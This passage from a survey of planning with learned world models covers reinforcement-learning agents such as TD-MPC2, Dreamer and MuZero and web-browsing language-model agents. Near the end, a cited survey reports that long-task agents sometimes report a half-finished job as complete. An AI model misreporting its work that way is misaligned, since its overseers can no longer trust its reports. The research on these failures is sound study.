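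Hansen and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks with the same settings. In all four groups of tasks, it did better overall than SAC, its predecessor TD-MPC, and DreamerV3, another agent with a learned model. On the hardest grasping task, which involves 74 different objects, it succeeded over 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn within the same number of steps. Each result comes from only three training runs. The researchers no longer included PETS or MBPO among the leading methods for comparison.

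On ten tasks where the agents had to work from images, TD-MPC2 lost its lead and did about as well as DreamerV3 and the model-free method DrQ-v2.

TD-MPC2 learns several value functions, and one experiment used their disagreement to penalize uncertain plans. The agent had learned 80 tasks from a fixed set of data, so it couldn't correct a mistake by trying things out. A small penalty improved its average score, but a large one lowered it. This fits the earlier argument that pessimism can help but has drawbacks.

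*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control in the mid-2020s, and lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

### Training a policy in imagination

Like MBPO, the Dreamer agents use background planning, but they predict hidden states instead of full ones. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, Dreamer starts from stored real experience and uses its model to imagine what its policy would do next. It trains the policy and a value function on these imagined sequences alone. Unlike MuZero, Dreamer also learns to reconstruct the original image from the hidden state, so the model must keep details that may not affect the decision.

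DreamerV3, the agent that TD-MPC2 outperformed on control tasks, handled over 150 tasks with the same settings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), it was the first program to learn from scratch to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, a task that requires gathering materials and making a series of tools first. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that it managed this only occasionally. *Driving into the Future* (2023) reports that an earlier Dreamer had also learned to control four physical robots.

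DreamerV3 learned by playing, whereas its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds from recordings, without acting in the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first trained a model to predict video frames, using many recordings that didn't include the player's actions and a smaller number that did. They then trained a policy to imitate the recorded play, and finally improved it using rewards in rollouts generated by the model.

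Dreamer 4 is the first agent to get diamonds this way, a task that takes over 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. It did substantially better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent that learned from recordings, while using a hundredth of the data. This is strong evidence that a learned model can be accurate enough to improve a policy without further real experience, although being the first to get diamonds is a weaker achievement than getting them reliably.

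But imagination doesn't cover the whole task. Dreamer 4 uses a discount rate of 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value and one 20,000 steps away for practically nothing. The agent can't learn the route to a diamond from that distant reward alone. It also trains on other tasks and starts out behaving like the recorded players.

An agent that learns only from recordings can't find its model's errors by acting on the predictions. Hafner and colleagues penalise the policy for departing too far from the recorded behaviour, which probably also keeps it in situations where the model is reliable. Their training method uses only whether an imagined result was better or worse than expected, not by how much. They chose it to balance tasks with different reward scales, but it should also limit the influence of a few rollouts that the model greatly overrates. To reduce compounding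 error, they add a little noise to the earlier frames before the model predicts the next one, so that small mistakes in those frames affect the prediction less.

### Planning on real robots

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested decision-time planning on physical robot arms. They trained a network on over a million hours of internet video to predict missing parts of a scene. The network predicts *features*, numbers that summarise the image, so it can ignore unpredictable details such as the position of every leaf on a tree. They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict how the features will change when the arm moves.

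A person gives the robot a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program considers 800 possible movements in each of ten rounds, predicts the features that would follow, and chooses the movement that brings them closest to those of the photograph. After the robot moves, the program observes the result and replans. It predicts only one step ahead, so errors can't compound. In one check, it chose a movement in the right direction but only about half as long as the correct one. Such an error is fairly harmless because the program replans and the arm can move again.

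The researchers tested the planner on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot behaviour without planning. The table gives average success rates over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
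| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Planning gave no advantage in simple reaching and little in moving the box. The other differences are large, although the exact rates are uncertain. With 20 trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. It's odd that the planner grasped the box in only 25% of the grasping trials but completed 65% of the pick-and-place trials, which also required a grasp.

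Assran and colleagues also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, even though it considered only a tenth as many candidates. In the same laboratory, the Cosmos planner reached the right position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task.

The researchers did the long-range planning in these tests by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The program switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The robot needed them because it looked only one step ahead and could only move towards the photograph it had, but to pick up a cup it may first have to move away from the cup's final position. The researchers also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked, because the robot's base was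 often out of view, which made it hard for the model to infer which way the arm would move. They expect longer plans to be harder because errors compound and the search grows.

### What a benchmark win can show

These results show that planning with a learned model can work in a wide range of tasks, but they are much weaker evidence about why it works. For example, TD-MPC2 scored higher than DreamerV3, but the two differ in whether they search before acting and whether they reconstruct observations. In the tests, DreamerV3 also had about four times as many parameters and trained far more often on each piece of data. Any one of these differences, or several together, could explain TD-MPC2's higher scores.

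The robot comparison has the same problem. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings but not on the internet video used to train V-JEPA 2, so the planner may have succeeded partly because it had better visual features. The comparison with Cosmos is closer, since both systems used the same search method. But V-JEPA 2 was fast enough to evaluate ten times as many candidates in each round, so its advantage may reflect speed rather than more accurate predictions.

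Results are also hard to compare between papers. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists fragmented evaluation among the field's persistent problems, along with compounding error and the difficulty of moving from simulators to the physical world. Even a direct measure of accuracy wouldn't show how well a model supports planning, since MBPO's 200-step rollouts were fairly accurate but worked less well than short ones. To find out what the search contributes, researchers have to remove it from a system such as TD-MPC2 or MuZero and leave the rest unchanged.

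## Experiments that vary model error and search separately

MuZero searches during training to choose actions and to produce targets for its policy network, and it searches during testing to choose actions. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) switched these uses on and off separately without changing the rest of the program.

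### Removing search from MuZero

The experiments used eight tasks: two Atari games, a small version of Pac-Man, Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three simulated control problems. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
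| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| Training and test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Searching at test time helped a lot only in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-jointed pendulum.

The search didn't need to be deep, either. Agents that looked only two steps ahead during training did reasonably well even in Sokoban and Go, though deeper search still helped there. Shallow search probably works because each search improves the value function, so the next one evaluates its final states more accurately. More simulations per move helped in every task up to a point, but in many tasks too many lowered the score.

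### Giving MuZero the real rules

Hamrick and colleagues then let trained agents search with the real simulator instead of their learned model. The median gain was only about 2 percentage points, whereas scores should have risen sharply if model error had been limiting the agents. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator also contained information that players can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

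Replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search did far more damage. The tree search concentrates on actions that the policy network suggests, whereas breadth-first search tries them all. In Sokoban, the agent has five actions, so it can try each once and take the one with the highest value. Even with the real rules, this worked much worse than following the policy network without any search. The value function must be at fault, because it was the only learned part that this search used. It had learned mostly from actions that the policy favoured, so its estimates for other actions were poor, and trying every action exposed the agent to the optimizer's curse.

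The same weakness limited planning in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations per move, and then scores fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but scores levelled off far below what training on the new mazes would have achieved, and eventually fell as search increased further.

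This is evidence against a simple version of the argument that planning lets agents solve new problems. These agents could predict the new mazes perfectly but still couldn't evaluate where they ended up. The experiments used only one program, though, mostly on tasks where the agent sees nearly everything and little happens by chance.

### Sampling plans when the model is perfect

*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example in which both the model and the value function are exact. An agent has to move along a chain to a reward at the end. At each step, one of ten actions takes it forward and the other nine put it in a trap it can never leave. The agent samples 1,000 plans at random, simulates them and chooses the one with the highest value.

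A plan is worthless unless every action in it is correct. With $A$ actions, plans of $n$ steps and $m$ samples, the probability of finding at least one useful plan is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

This is about 63% for three-step plans and about $10^{-7}$ for ten-step plans. Refining the best candidates over several rounds, as PETS does, wouldn't help with the ten-step plans, because the candidates are almost certainly all worth zero.

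The agent would succeed easily if it looked only one step ahead, because the exact value function gives a positive value to just one of the ten next states. A longer horizon hurts here because the agent evaluates each plan only at its end, and nearly every plan has reached the trap by then.

A policy network that suggests good plans would also solve the problem. If it picked the right action 90% of the time, about 35% of its ten-step plans would be correct, and 24 plans, the number TD-MPC2 takes from its policy, would almost certainly include a correct one. The example is therefore a strong argument against blind sampling over long horizons, but a weak one against search guided by a good policy.

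### The same search in two agents

To test whether model accuracy explains when search helps, Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2, which searches three steps ahead, with a similar agent called MR.Q. MR.Q also learns to predict the next state and reward, but only to give its network useful features, and it acts on its learned policy without searching. They added TD-MPC2's search procedure to MR.Q and removed it from TD-MPC2, then tested all four versions on 17 simulated control tasks.

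Search lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of the 17 tasks. It raised TD-MPC2's score on 12 and lowered it on five. In the half-cheetah task, search reduced MR.Q's score from about 12,900 to 4,500 and raised TD-MPC2's by about 6,500, even though MR.Q's measured model error was only about a third of TD-MPC2's.

The errors aren't perfectly comparable, because each agent predicts its own hidden features. Chang and colleagues adjusted MR.Q to put the features on a similar scale. Across all the tasks, the two models had errors of similar size, so a difference in accuracy probably doesn't explain why the results differed so much.

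### How search distorts the value function

Chang and colleagues blame the way the agents learn values. Both update their estimates from stored experience using

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

The last term is the value of what the policy $\pi$ would do next. But if the agent searches, its stored experience consists of actions the search chose, which may differ from the policy's.

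Suppose a robot comes to a junction where its policy would turn right. The search correctly predicts a poor reward on the right, so the robot always turns left. Its experience then contains no right turns, and its value for turning right is a guess. If the guess is too high, each update carries the error back to the states that lead to the junction. A robot that followed its policy would correct the value after turning right and receiving less reward than it estimated, but the robot that searches never gets that experience.

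The agent could use search to decide what it would do next in every update, but each update would then need 256 searches, one for each stored example it uses.

Chang and colleagues compared the agents' value estimates with the rewards they actually collected. Adding search to MR.Q caused considerable overestimation in nearly every task. The overestimation was lowest in Ant, the only task where search helped. TD-MPC2 overestimated less overall, but its overestimation was high in the five tasks where it did better without search.

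This pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The researchers measured overestimation as a percentage of the real return, so an agent that performed badly for some other reason would also seem to overestimate more. A better test is to reduce the overestimation and see whether search then helps.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

The modified agent, MRS.Q, has ten value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, both when it updates values and when it evaluates the end of a simulated plan. A plan can then score highly only if all ten functions give its final state a high value, which is a form of the pessimism discussed earlier.

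The researchers tested MRS.Q on more than 50 tasks and used the same settings on all of them. The table gives average scores. Each row has its own scale, and a Gym score of 1 matches TD3, an older model-free method.

| Group of tasks | MR.Q | MR.Q with search | TD-MPC2 | MRS.Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Humanoid robots without hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
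| Humanoid robots with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Using the lowest of ten value estimates removed most of the harm that search had done to MR.Q. With two value functions instead of ten, the agent's score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the robots with hands. Using the lowest of ten also raised TD-MPC2's average in all four groups, though the gain on Gym was too small to be certain.

It is less clear whether search is worth adding. MRS.Q was far better than the original MR.Q on humanoid robots with hands, but only slightly better on Gym and slightly worse on the Control Suite. The main comparison also leaves out an agent with ten value functions and no search, so some of the gain might come from the extra value functions rather than search. In a timing test, MRS.Q took 53 hours to train and MR.Q took 10, and search accounted for most of the difference.

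### Accurate models that lead to bad plans

In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Lambert, Amos and colleagues varied the model instead. They use the term *objective mismatch* for training a model to predict well and then using it to earn reward, in the hope that better predictions will lead to more reward.

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" trained 1,000 models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for the half-cheetah, and planned with each using PETS. Models that were more accurate on data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but accuracy on data from the full range of states had no clear relationship to reward.

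They also looked for a model that predicted accurately but led to bad plans. They started with a pole-balancing model whose plans earned a reward of 176, then adjusted its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering its measured accuracy. The reward fell to 98, and the accuracy improved slightly. Ordinary training may rarely produce such a model, but the experiment shows that accuracy on test data doesn't guarantee good plans.

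The obvious remedy is to emphasize the states that matter when training the model. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to examples near an expert's path, which helped when data were scarce but requires knowing a good solution in advance. Training only on examples very close to the path made the agent worse, because small disturbances took it to states the model hadn't learned. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, survey the many remedies that followed and still consider how best to learn the model an open question.

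One-step accuracy can also matter for nearby goals but not for distant ones. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) compared three models of a point moving between two rooms, whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. For goals 25 frames away, the more accurate models did better. For goals 100 frames away, the least accurate model reached 80% of them, while the other two reached 26% and 14%. Each model was trained only once, so these results don't establish that inaccuracy helps.

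### Equal error in different places

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) kept the total error nearly constant and moved it from one part of the state to another. The agent moves through an 8×8 grid that a wall divides in two. It has 60 steps to pick up a key, open the only door and reach a goal on the other side.

Twelve numbers describe each state. Six affect the decision: the two coordinates of the agent, the two coordinates of the key, whether the agent is carrying the key and whether the door is open. The other six describe a colour, a light that switches on and off, and two moving objects that have no effect on anything else. *Decision-relevant error* is prediction error on the six that matter. Wang and colleagues measure it over a rollout of $H=10$ steps as the average of

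$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2,$$

where $\hat s_{t,j}$ and $s_{t,j}$ are the predicted and true values of number $j$ after $t$ steps. The weights $w_j$ are zero for the irrelevant numbers. Giving all twelve the same weight produces the total error.

The researchers built 48 models by adding different amounts of random noise to the true rules, and trained seven more as neural networks. In the main experiment, the planner simulated all 256 sequences of four moves, looked up the exact value of each predicted final state, made the first move of the best sequence and replanned.

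| Noise added to the true rules | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Irrelevant numbers only | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Mostly relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.235 | 37% |

The last two models differ by less than 1% in total error but by 60 percentage points in success. Across all 55 models, the rank correlation with success was −0.25 for total error and −0.84 for decision-relevant error, where −1 would mean that success always falls as error rises.

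Small relevant errors did not reduce success, which stayed at 97% with noise of up to 0.1 grid cells per move, then fell to 85% at 0.2 and 46% at 0.3. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, so small errors have no effect until they add up enough to change the cell. After four moves, noise of 0.1 cells per move puts a coordinate in the wrong cell about 1% of the time, while noise of 0.35 does so nearly half the time.

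As expected, irrelevant errors were harmless, because this planner never uses the irrelevant numbers. Wang and colleagues accept that this result is true by definition. The more useful finding is that the usual measure of accuracy is a poor guide to the resulting plans.

### Planning depth and a change of task

Search depth also affects how much a relevant error matters. Wang and colleagues compared planners that looked one, two and four steps ahead. Irrelevant noise was harmless at every depth, but relevant noise did more damage the further the planner looked. Each extra step adds noise to the predictions. A four-step search also picks the best of 256 noisy predictions, while a one-step search picks the best of four, so the optimizer's curse probably contributes to the damage.

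A second task made the colour determine which of two places was the goal and which was a hazard that ended the attempt. One model had noise on the colour and another had noise on the switching light. In the original task, both succeeded 97% of the time. In the second task, the model with noise on the colour succeeded only 82% of the time, and most of its failures ended in the hazard. The other model's success rate stayed at 97%.

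The models tied on the first task, and the one with slightly lower total error did worse on the second. Wang and colleagues loosely call this a reversal of the models' rankings. Even so, no single accuracy score can rank models for every task, which fits the earlier result that a value-equivalent model may fail when the goal changes.

### Rare events and unknown relevance

Decision-relevant error worked much less well on the seven neural networks. Neither measure ranked them reliably, although seven models are too few for a firm conclusion. The network with the lowest decision-relevant error was trained only on the relevant numbers, and it succeeded 4% of the time. Its rollouts soon drifted to states unlike its training data.

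Another network learned from random moves, which rarely led to the key. It predicted most things well, but after a pickup it gave "carrying the key" a value of 0.19 instead of 1. The planner treated anything below 0.5 as not carrying, so the door stayed locked in every simulated plan and the agent never reached the goal. Average prediction error doesn't reveal a failure like this, because thousands of ordinary steps outweigh the one missed event.

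It is also hard to know which features are relevant. Wang and colleagues tried to estimate relevance from data, but their method put about 40% of the weight on irrelevant features and predicted success no better than total error did. Wrongly adding one feature, colour, to the relevant set weakened the correlation from −0.98 to −0.45 among the 48 noisy models.

Their results come from one small world and a planner with exact values. That planner can't develop the overestimation that Chang and colleagues found, so the experiment can't show whether model error or value error matters more in ordinary agents.

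### Comparing chosen plans with their real outcomes

*pico-WAM* (Pandya, 2026) tested a small model with no learned value function. The agent has to push a T-shaped block onto a target. It generates 256 candidate plans of 12 steps, most of them variations on its policy's output. It scores each plan by how close the model predicts the block and the agent will get to their goal positions, and it replans after every step.

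A model that learns only from human demonstrations is trained on just the actions people chose, but a planner also has to evaluate other actions. Pandya therefore trained a second model on the demonstrations plus simulated results of randomly altered actions. The two models predicted the results of actions in held-out demonstrations about equally well, but for random actions, the second model's error in the block's position was about half the first model's.

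That difference greatly improved planning, raising the average share of the target that the block covered from 43.8% to 78.4%. Planning with the demonstration-only model did much worse than following the same network's policy, which covered 72.1%. Wang and colleagues note that *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) found a similar weakness in MuZero, whose model is accurate for familiar behaviour but much less so for unfamiliar policies.

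Even the better model greatly overestimated progress on the plans the agent chose with it. It predicted an average of 10.9 pixels, but when Pandya replayed those plans in the simulator, the average was 1.2. The optimizer's curse probably accounts for some of this gap.

Pandya then replaced parts of the planner with the exact simulator. Using it to score the candidates raised coverage by 12.2 percentage points, but using it only to help generate them made no detectable difference.

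Even with exact dynamics, the planner needed a good starting point for its search. Coverage was 89.9% when each new search started from the policy's current suggestion and 49.4% when it started from the previous plan. Planning also did not clearly beat imitation. A policy that copied the demonstrations covered 78.3% of the target, and in a separate door-opening task, imitation succeeded 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the better planner.

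### Is model accuracy the bottleneck?

Several other experiments have replaced a learned model with an exact one, with mixed results. *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods* (Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues, 2024) did this in agents that simulate a few steps to improve their value estimates during training, and the agents learned only marginally faster. In *IMWM* (2026), the exact model barely improved planning and made it worse on one task, apparently because the search still failed to find good plans.

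These results agree with Hamrick and Chang's but seem to conflict with Pandya's, where exact scoring helped a great deal. The agents use their models differently, though: Pandya's planner scores a plan entirely from 12 predicted states, while TD-MPC2's scores depend mostly on a learned estimate of what comes later. Making the predictions exact does not correct most of the errors in that estimate. An earlier version of Palenicek and colleagues' paper, *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), makes a similar distinction, noting that agents that train on simulated experience, as Dyna does, clearly benefit from a perfect model.

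The benefit of improving a model also depends on how accurate it already is. In the gridworld, reducing the noise from 0.35 cells to 0.1 raised success from 37% to 97%, but reducing it from 0.1 to zero raised success no further. An experiment that starts with a good model can therefore show little benefit from greater accuracy, even though improving a poor model would help a lot. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues' experiments support the claim that accuracy isn't sufficient, but not that it is generally less important than overestimation.

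Model error may also seem less important than it is because designers have already limited its effects. Most of these agents look only a few steps ahead, partly because longer rollouts with learned models have worked badly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested longer rollouts with a simulated robot arm. When looking twenty steps ahead, the planner with the learned model achieved only 29–39% of the improvement that the planner with exact dynamics did, although the two also scored their plans differently. An exact model may therefore help an agent that has to plan far ahead much more than the experiments with three-step searches suggest.

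## Language-model agents that plan with predicted outcomes

Most of the agents described so far learned their models from scratch, usually for one environment at a time. A language model starts with a rough model of many environments, because its training text describes what happens when people click buttons, open doors and book flights. Given a description of a situation and an action, it can describe what would follow. The agent can then ask it how close that result is to the goal, and an ordinary search procedure keeps the action with the best result.

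### A flight search, step by step

Deng, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *SIMURA*, built a web-browsing agent on this plan. In one of their examples, a user wants the cheapest one-way flight from Boston to Los Angeles next Wednesday. The agent has already filled in the form on a flight website and pressed the search button. It chooses its next action as follows:

1. It asks a language model to summarise the current page in words.
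2. It asks 20 times for a next action and merges the answers that mean the same thing. One answer might be to select the tab marked "Cheapest", and another to open the first flight on the list.
3. For each distinct action, it asks for a summary of the page that would follow.
4. It asks 20 times how far each predicted page has got towards the goal, turns the answers into numbers and averages them.
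5. It takes the action with the highest average, here the "Cheapest" tab, and translates it into a click on a particular element of the page.
6. It reads the new page and replans.

The agent looks only one step ahead, so prediction errors can't compound along a rollout. It also works with summaries, so it doesn't have to predict adverts and page layout. To choose this click, it only has to predict that the tab will bring up the cheapest flights. It can't predict next Wednesday's fares, so it has to get those from the real page.

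### What the simulated step adds

Deng and colleagues tested the agent in late 2024 with GPT-4o, then a leading model. GPT-4o also wrote the 90 flight requests, each with three to eight requirements, such as a return after a ten-day stay. Fares change constantly, so there was no fixed list of correct answers. A language model judged whether each answer matched the pages the agent had seen and met the requirements. Of the other two tests, one used questions that require several websites, and the other used tasks from WebArena, a set of working copies of popular kinds of website.

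| Test | A different browsing agent | SimuRA without simulation | SimuRA with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 flight searches | 0% | 14.4% | 32.2% |
| 100 questions across websites | 17.0% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| 100 WebArena tasks | 12.0% | 19.0% | 23.0% |

The rise from 0% to 32.2% exaggerates the benefit of planning. The agent that scored 0% was a different program, and 93% of its runs ended because it made too many errors operating the browser. The agent in the middle column is a better baseline because it differs from the full agent only in taking the first action proposed. Adding simulation more than doubled its success rate in flight searches, partly by making it repeat itself less. The share of runs that ended because the agent kept taking the same action fell from 44.4% to 18.9%.

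The other gains are less convincing. On the questions that span websites, the agent got more of the facts right, but the share of completely correct answers rose only from 3% to 4%. The gain on WebArena is four tasks out of 100, which could easily be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues also tried two early reasoning models, now long out of date, as planners without simulation. o1 succeeded in only 1.1% of flight searches and o3-mini in only 3.3%. The performance of their simulation method also depended on the language model. On the questions across websites, it did worse with newer versions of GPT-4o, possibly because they responded differently to the same prompts.

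### Searching by acting

An agent can avoid prediction errors by trying the actions for real. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, using WebArena and VisualWebArena, a similar set of tasks that involve images. Their program keeps a list of actions to try, ranked by the score of the page each one starts from. It carries out the highest-ranked action, scores the page that appears and adds at most five new actions to the list. After visiting at most 20 pages, it goes to the highest-scoring one it has found.

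To score a page, GPT-4o judges 20 times whether the agent has succeeded (1), is on the way (0.5) or has failed (0), and the program averages the results. If four judgements are 1, twelve are 0.5 and four are 0, the page scores 0.5.

The browser's back button can lose typed text and the position on the page, so to try another option from an earlier page, the program resets the whole website and repeats every action that led there. A full search can also require up to 20 times as many calls to the language model as acting without search.

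Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on the 910 VisualWebArena tasks and from 15.0% to 19.2% on the 812 WebArena tasks. Koh and colleagues then varied the evaluator on 200 of the VisualWebArena tasks.

| How the search scored pages | Success |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| One judgement by GPT-4o | 28.5% |
| Average of 20 judgements by GPT-4o | 37.0% |
| The task's true success test | 43.5% |

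In the last row, the agent sees the exact result of every action it tries and recognises success without error, yet it fails on more than half the tasks. This is partly because it could carry out only five actions, while the hardest tasks take a person ten or more. The language model may also never have proposed the right action. The true test gives no credit for partial progress, so the agent can't use it to tell which actions bring it closer to success.

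### Actions that can't be undone

Koh and colleagues could reset their websites because they ran copies of them. In a real online shop, an agent that tests the "place order" button makes an actual purchase. Koh and colleagues suggest training a classifier to recognise such actions and exclude them from the search, or using a world model to simulate them. They also point out that searching by taking real actions suits work that is easy to undo, such as programming or editing a spreadsheet.

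Simulation removes the danger from the search but not from the action the agent finally takes. If the model predicts that a button will open a confirmation page but the button instead completes the purchase, the agent will discover the error only after buying. Simulation also requires fewer real actions but still takes a lot of computing time, and Deng and colleagues list slowness among their agent's main limitations.

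### Facts from earlier attempts

A language model's general knowledge doesn't include the details of a particular environment, like where the keys are in a house. *Improving LLM Agent Planning with In-Context Learning via Atomic Fact Augmentation* (Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that collects these details from experience. After each attempt, a language model writes down short facts that would have helped, such as the location of a hole that ended the attempt. The agent includes these facts whenever it later asks a language model to propose an action, predict its result or evaluate a state. It plans up to three steps ahead and considers up to four actions at each step.

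Holt and colleagues also tested an agent that collected facts but didn't search, to separate the two parts of the method. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 is the score of the full agent.

| Environment | Neither | Facts only | Facts and search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a small grid with holes | −166 | 90 | 100 |
| Gathering materials and making tools | 87 | 100 | 100 |
| Household task A | 59 | 22 | 100 |
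| Household task B | 56 | 68 | 100 |
| Household task C | 64 | 54 | 100 |

On the grid, nearly all the improvement came from knowing where the holes were. In the household tasks, search seems to have helped a great deal, although the full agent's scores there are uncertain by 43 to 53 points in either direction. On task A, the agent with facts but no search did worse than the agent with neither, and it isn't clear why.

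### Checking predictions with a small trained model

A language model may predict that a door has opened when it hasn't, then go on planning as if it were open. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) try to catch such mistakes with a second world model, a small neural network trained on the true results of actions. Their tasks consist of connected jobs, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed.

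The small network first predicts the result of every available action and gives the language model a shortlist of the most valuable and the riskiest. The language model chooses an action and predicts which statuses will change. If the two predictions overlap too little, the language model has to reconsider. The program also looks for a safer alternative if the network rates the chosen action as risky.

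In the main experiment, this method raised the success rate from 66.8% to 83.8%, and from 47.1% to 75.8% on long tasks. But a simulated agent made the decisions in those runs, not a language model. Song and Cai matched the agent's error rates to those of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the result depends on how well the simulation imitates that model.

In live runs on the same four groups of tasks, GPT-4o-mini completed every task with or without the small network, counting only the runs that finished. The network reduced the share of wrongly predicted statuses from 17.6% to 3.5% and increased the amount of text processed by about 20%. These runs support the claim that the hybrid predicts better, but the tasks were too easy to show whether it also plans better.

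In a further live test, on finding paths through a large database of facts, the network raised the success rate slightly, from 83.3% to 87.2%. Without it, GPT-4o-mini mispredicted 88.8% of the statuses but still usually succeeded, so most of those errors can't have been decision-relevant.

### Predicting only the useful actions

An agent can also make fewer bad predictions by predicting the outcomes of fewer actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026) restricts the model to *affordances*, which are actions that would achieve their intended result in the current state. For example, a robot arm can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it, so the planner doesn't need to predict what would happen if the arm tried to lift one from the bottom of a stack.

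This can greatly reduce the search. If there are 20 possible actions and a task needs one particular sequence of six, random search takes 64 million attempts on average. If the list narrows the choice to five actions, including all those the task needs, it takes about 16,000. But if the list leaves out an action the task needs, the planner will never succeed. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore let the search occasionally try actions that aren't on the list, much as Kujanpää and colleagues added single moves to their learned subgoals. They prove that a program can adjust how often it does this without knowing the best rate in advance. For sequences of six, it needs at most about 41 times as many attempts as it would with the best rate.

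In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to move coloured blocks close together. A language model predicted the results of actions, and for the second row of the table it also listed the possible actions. The figures are averages over four runs with three blocks.

| Actions the planner considered | Simulations to find a reward | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | None found in 4 | 40 | More than 10 |
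| Those the language model listed | 2.75 | 43 | 5 |
| Those truly possible | 2.5 | 16 | 2 |

The language model's list made the search succeed, but it didn't reduce the number of calls, because writing the list takes calls too. The correct list reduced the number of calls by more than half. In a separate test with an exact simulator and a limited search budget, errors in the list still made the planner fail badly, because an exact simulator helps little if the planner never uses it to test the right action.

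### Losing track of the current state

All these planners start from a description of the present, and if it is wrong, they predict outcomes for the wrong situation. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied how such descriptions become wrong as tasks get more complicated. In their main puzzle, an agent moves objects between rooms and containers for up to 40 steps. After each action, a language model updates a written record of where everything is, and they compare the record with the true state. The design follows earlier controlled tests such as PlanBench, a 2023 benchmark of planning and reasoning about change.

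An agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded when it had five rooms, containers and objects to track, and always failed with 20 or more. In a finer scan, its success rate fell most sharply at about 14. The sharpest drop came at about 19 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama 3 70B. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models collapse at higher counts, but these numbers don't clearly support that, because GPT-4o-mini is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o and its drop came later.

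Across three kinds of task, the accuracy of the agent's record fell below half before the agent first attempted an impossible action in 71–78% of the failed runs analysed, typically two steps earlier. The impossible action came first in at most 3%. Replanning offers little protection, because the agent failed to keep its record up to date even though it received an accurate observation after every action.

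The suddenness of the collapse is weaker evidence. Song and Cai chose the main puzzle partly because success dropped steeply in a trial run. Slightly less reliable tracking could also produce a steep fall without any special threshold, although they argue that a gradual build-up of errors would produce a gradual decline. An agent that has to get 40 steps right succeeds 67% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 13% of the time if each is 95% reliable.

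Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, find similar failures across 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks. Agents forget earlier decisions, drift from the goal or report a half-finished job as complete. According to the survey, the limit is often the *harness* (the software that manages the language model's memory, tools and retries), and the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness. The survey also notes that language models don't reliably improve their reasoning by checking it without outside information. This is a concern for planners like SimuRA, which use the same language model to predict an outcome and then judge it, so both steps may share a mistake.

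### What newer models achieve

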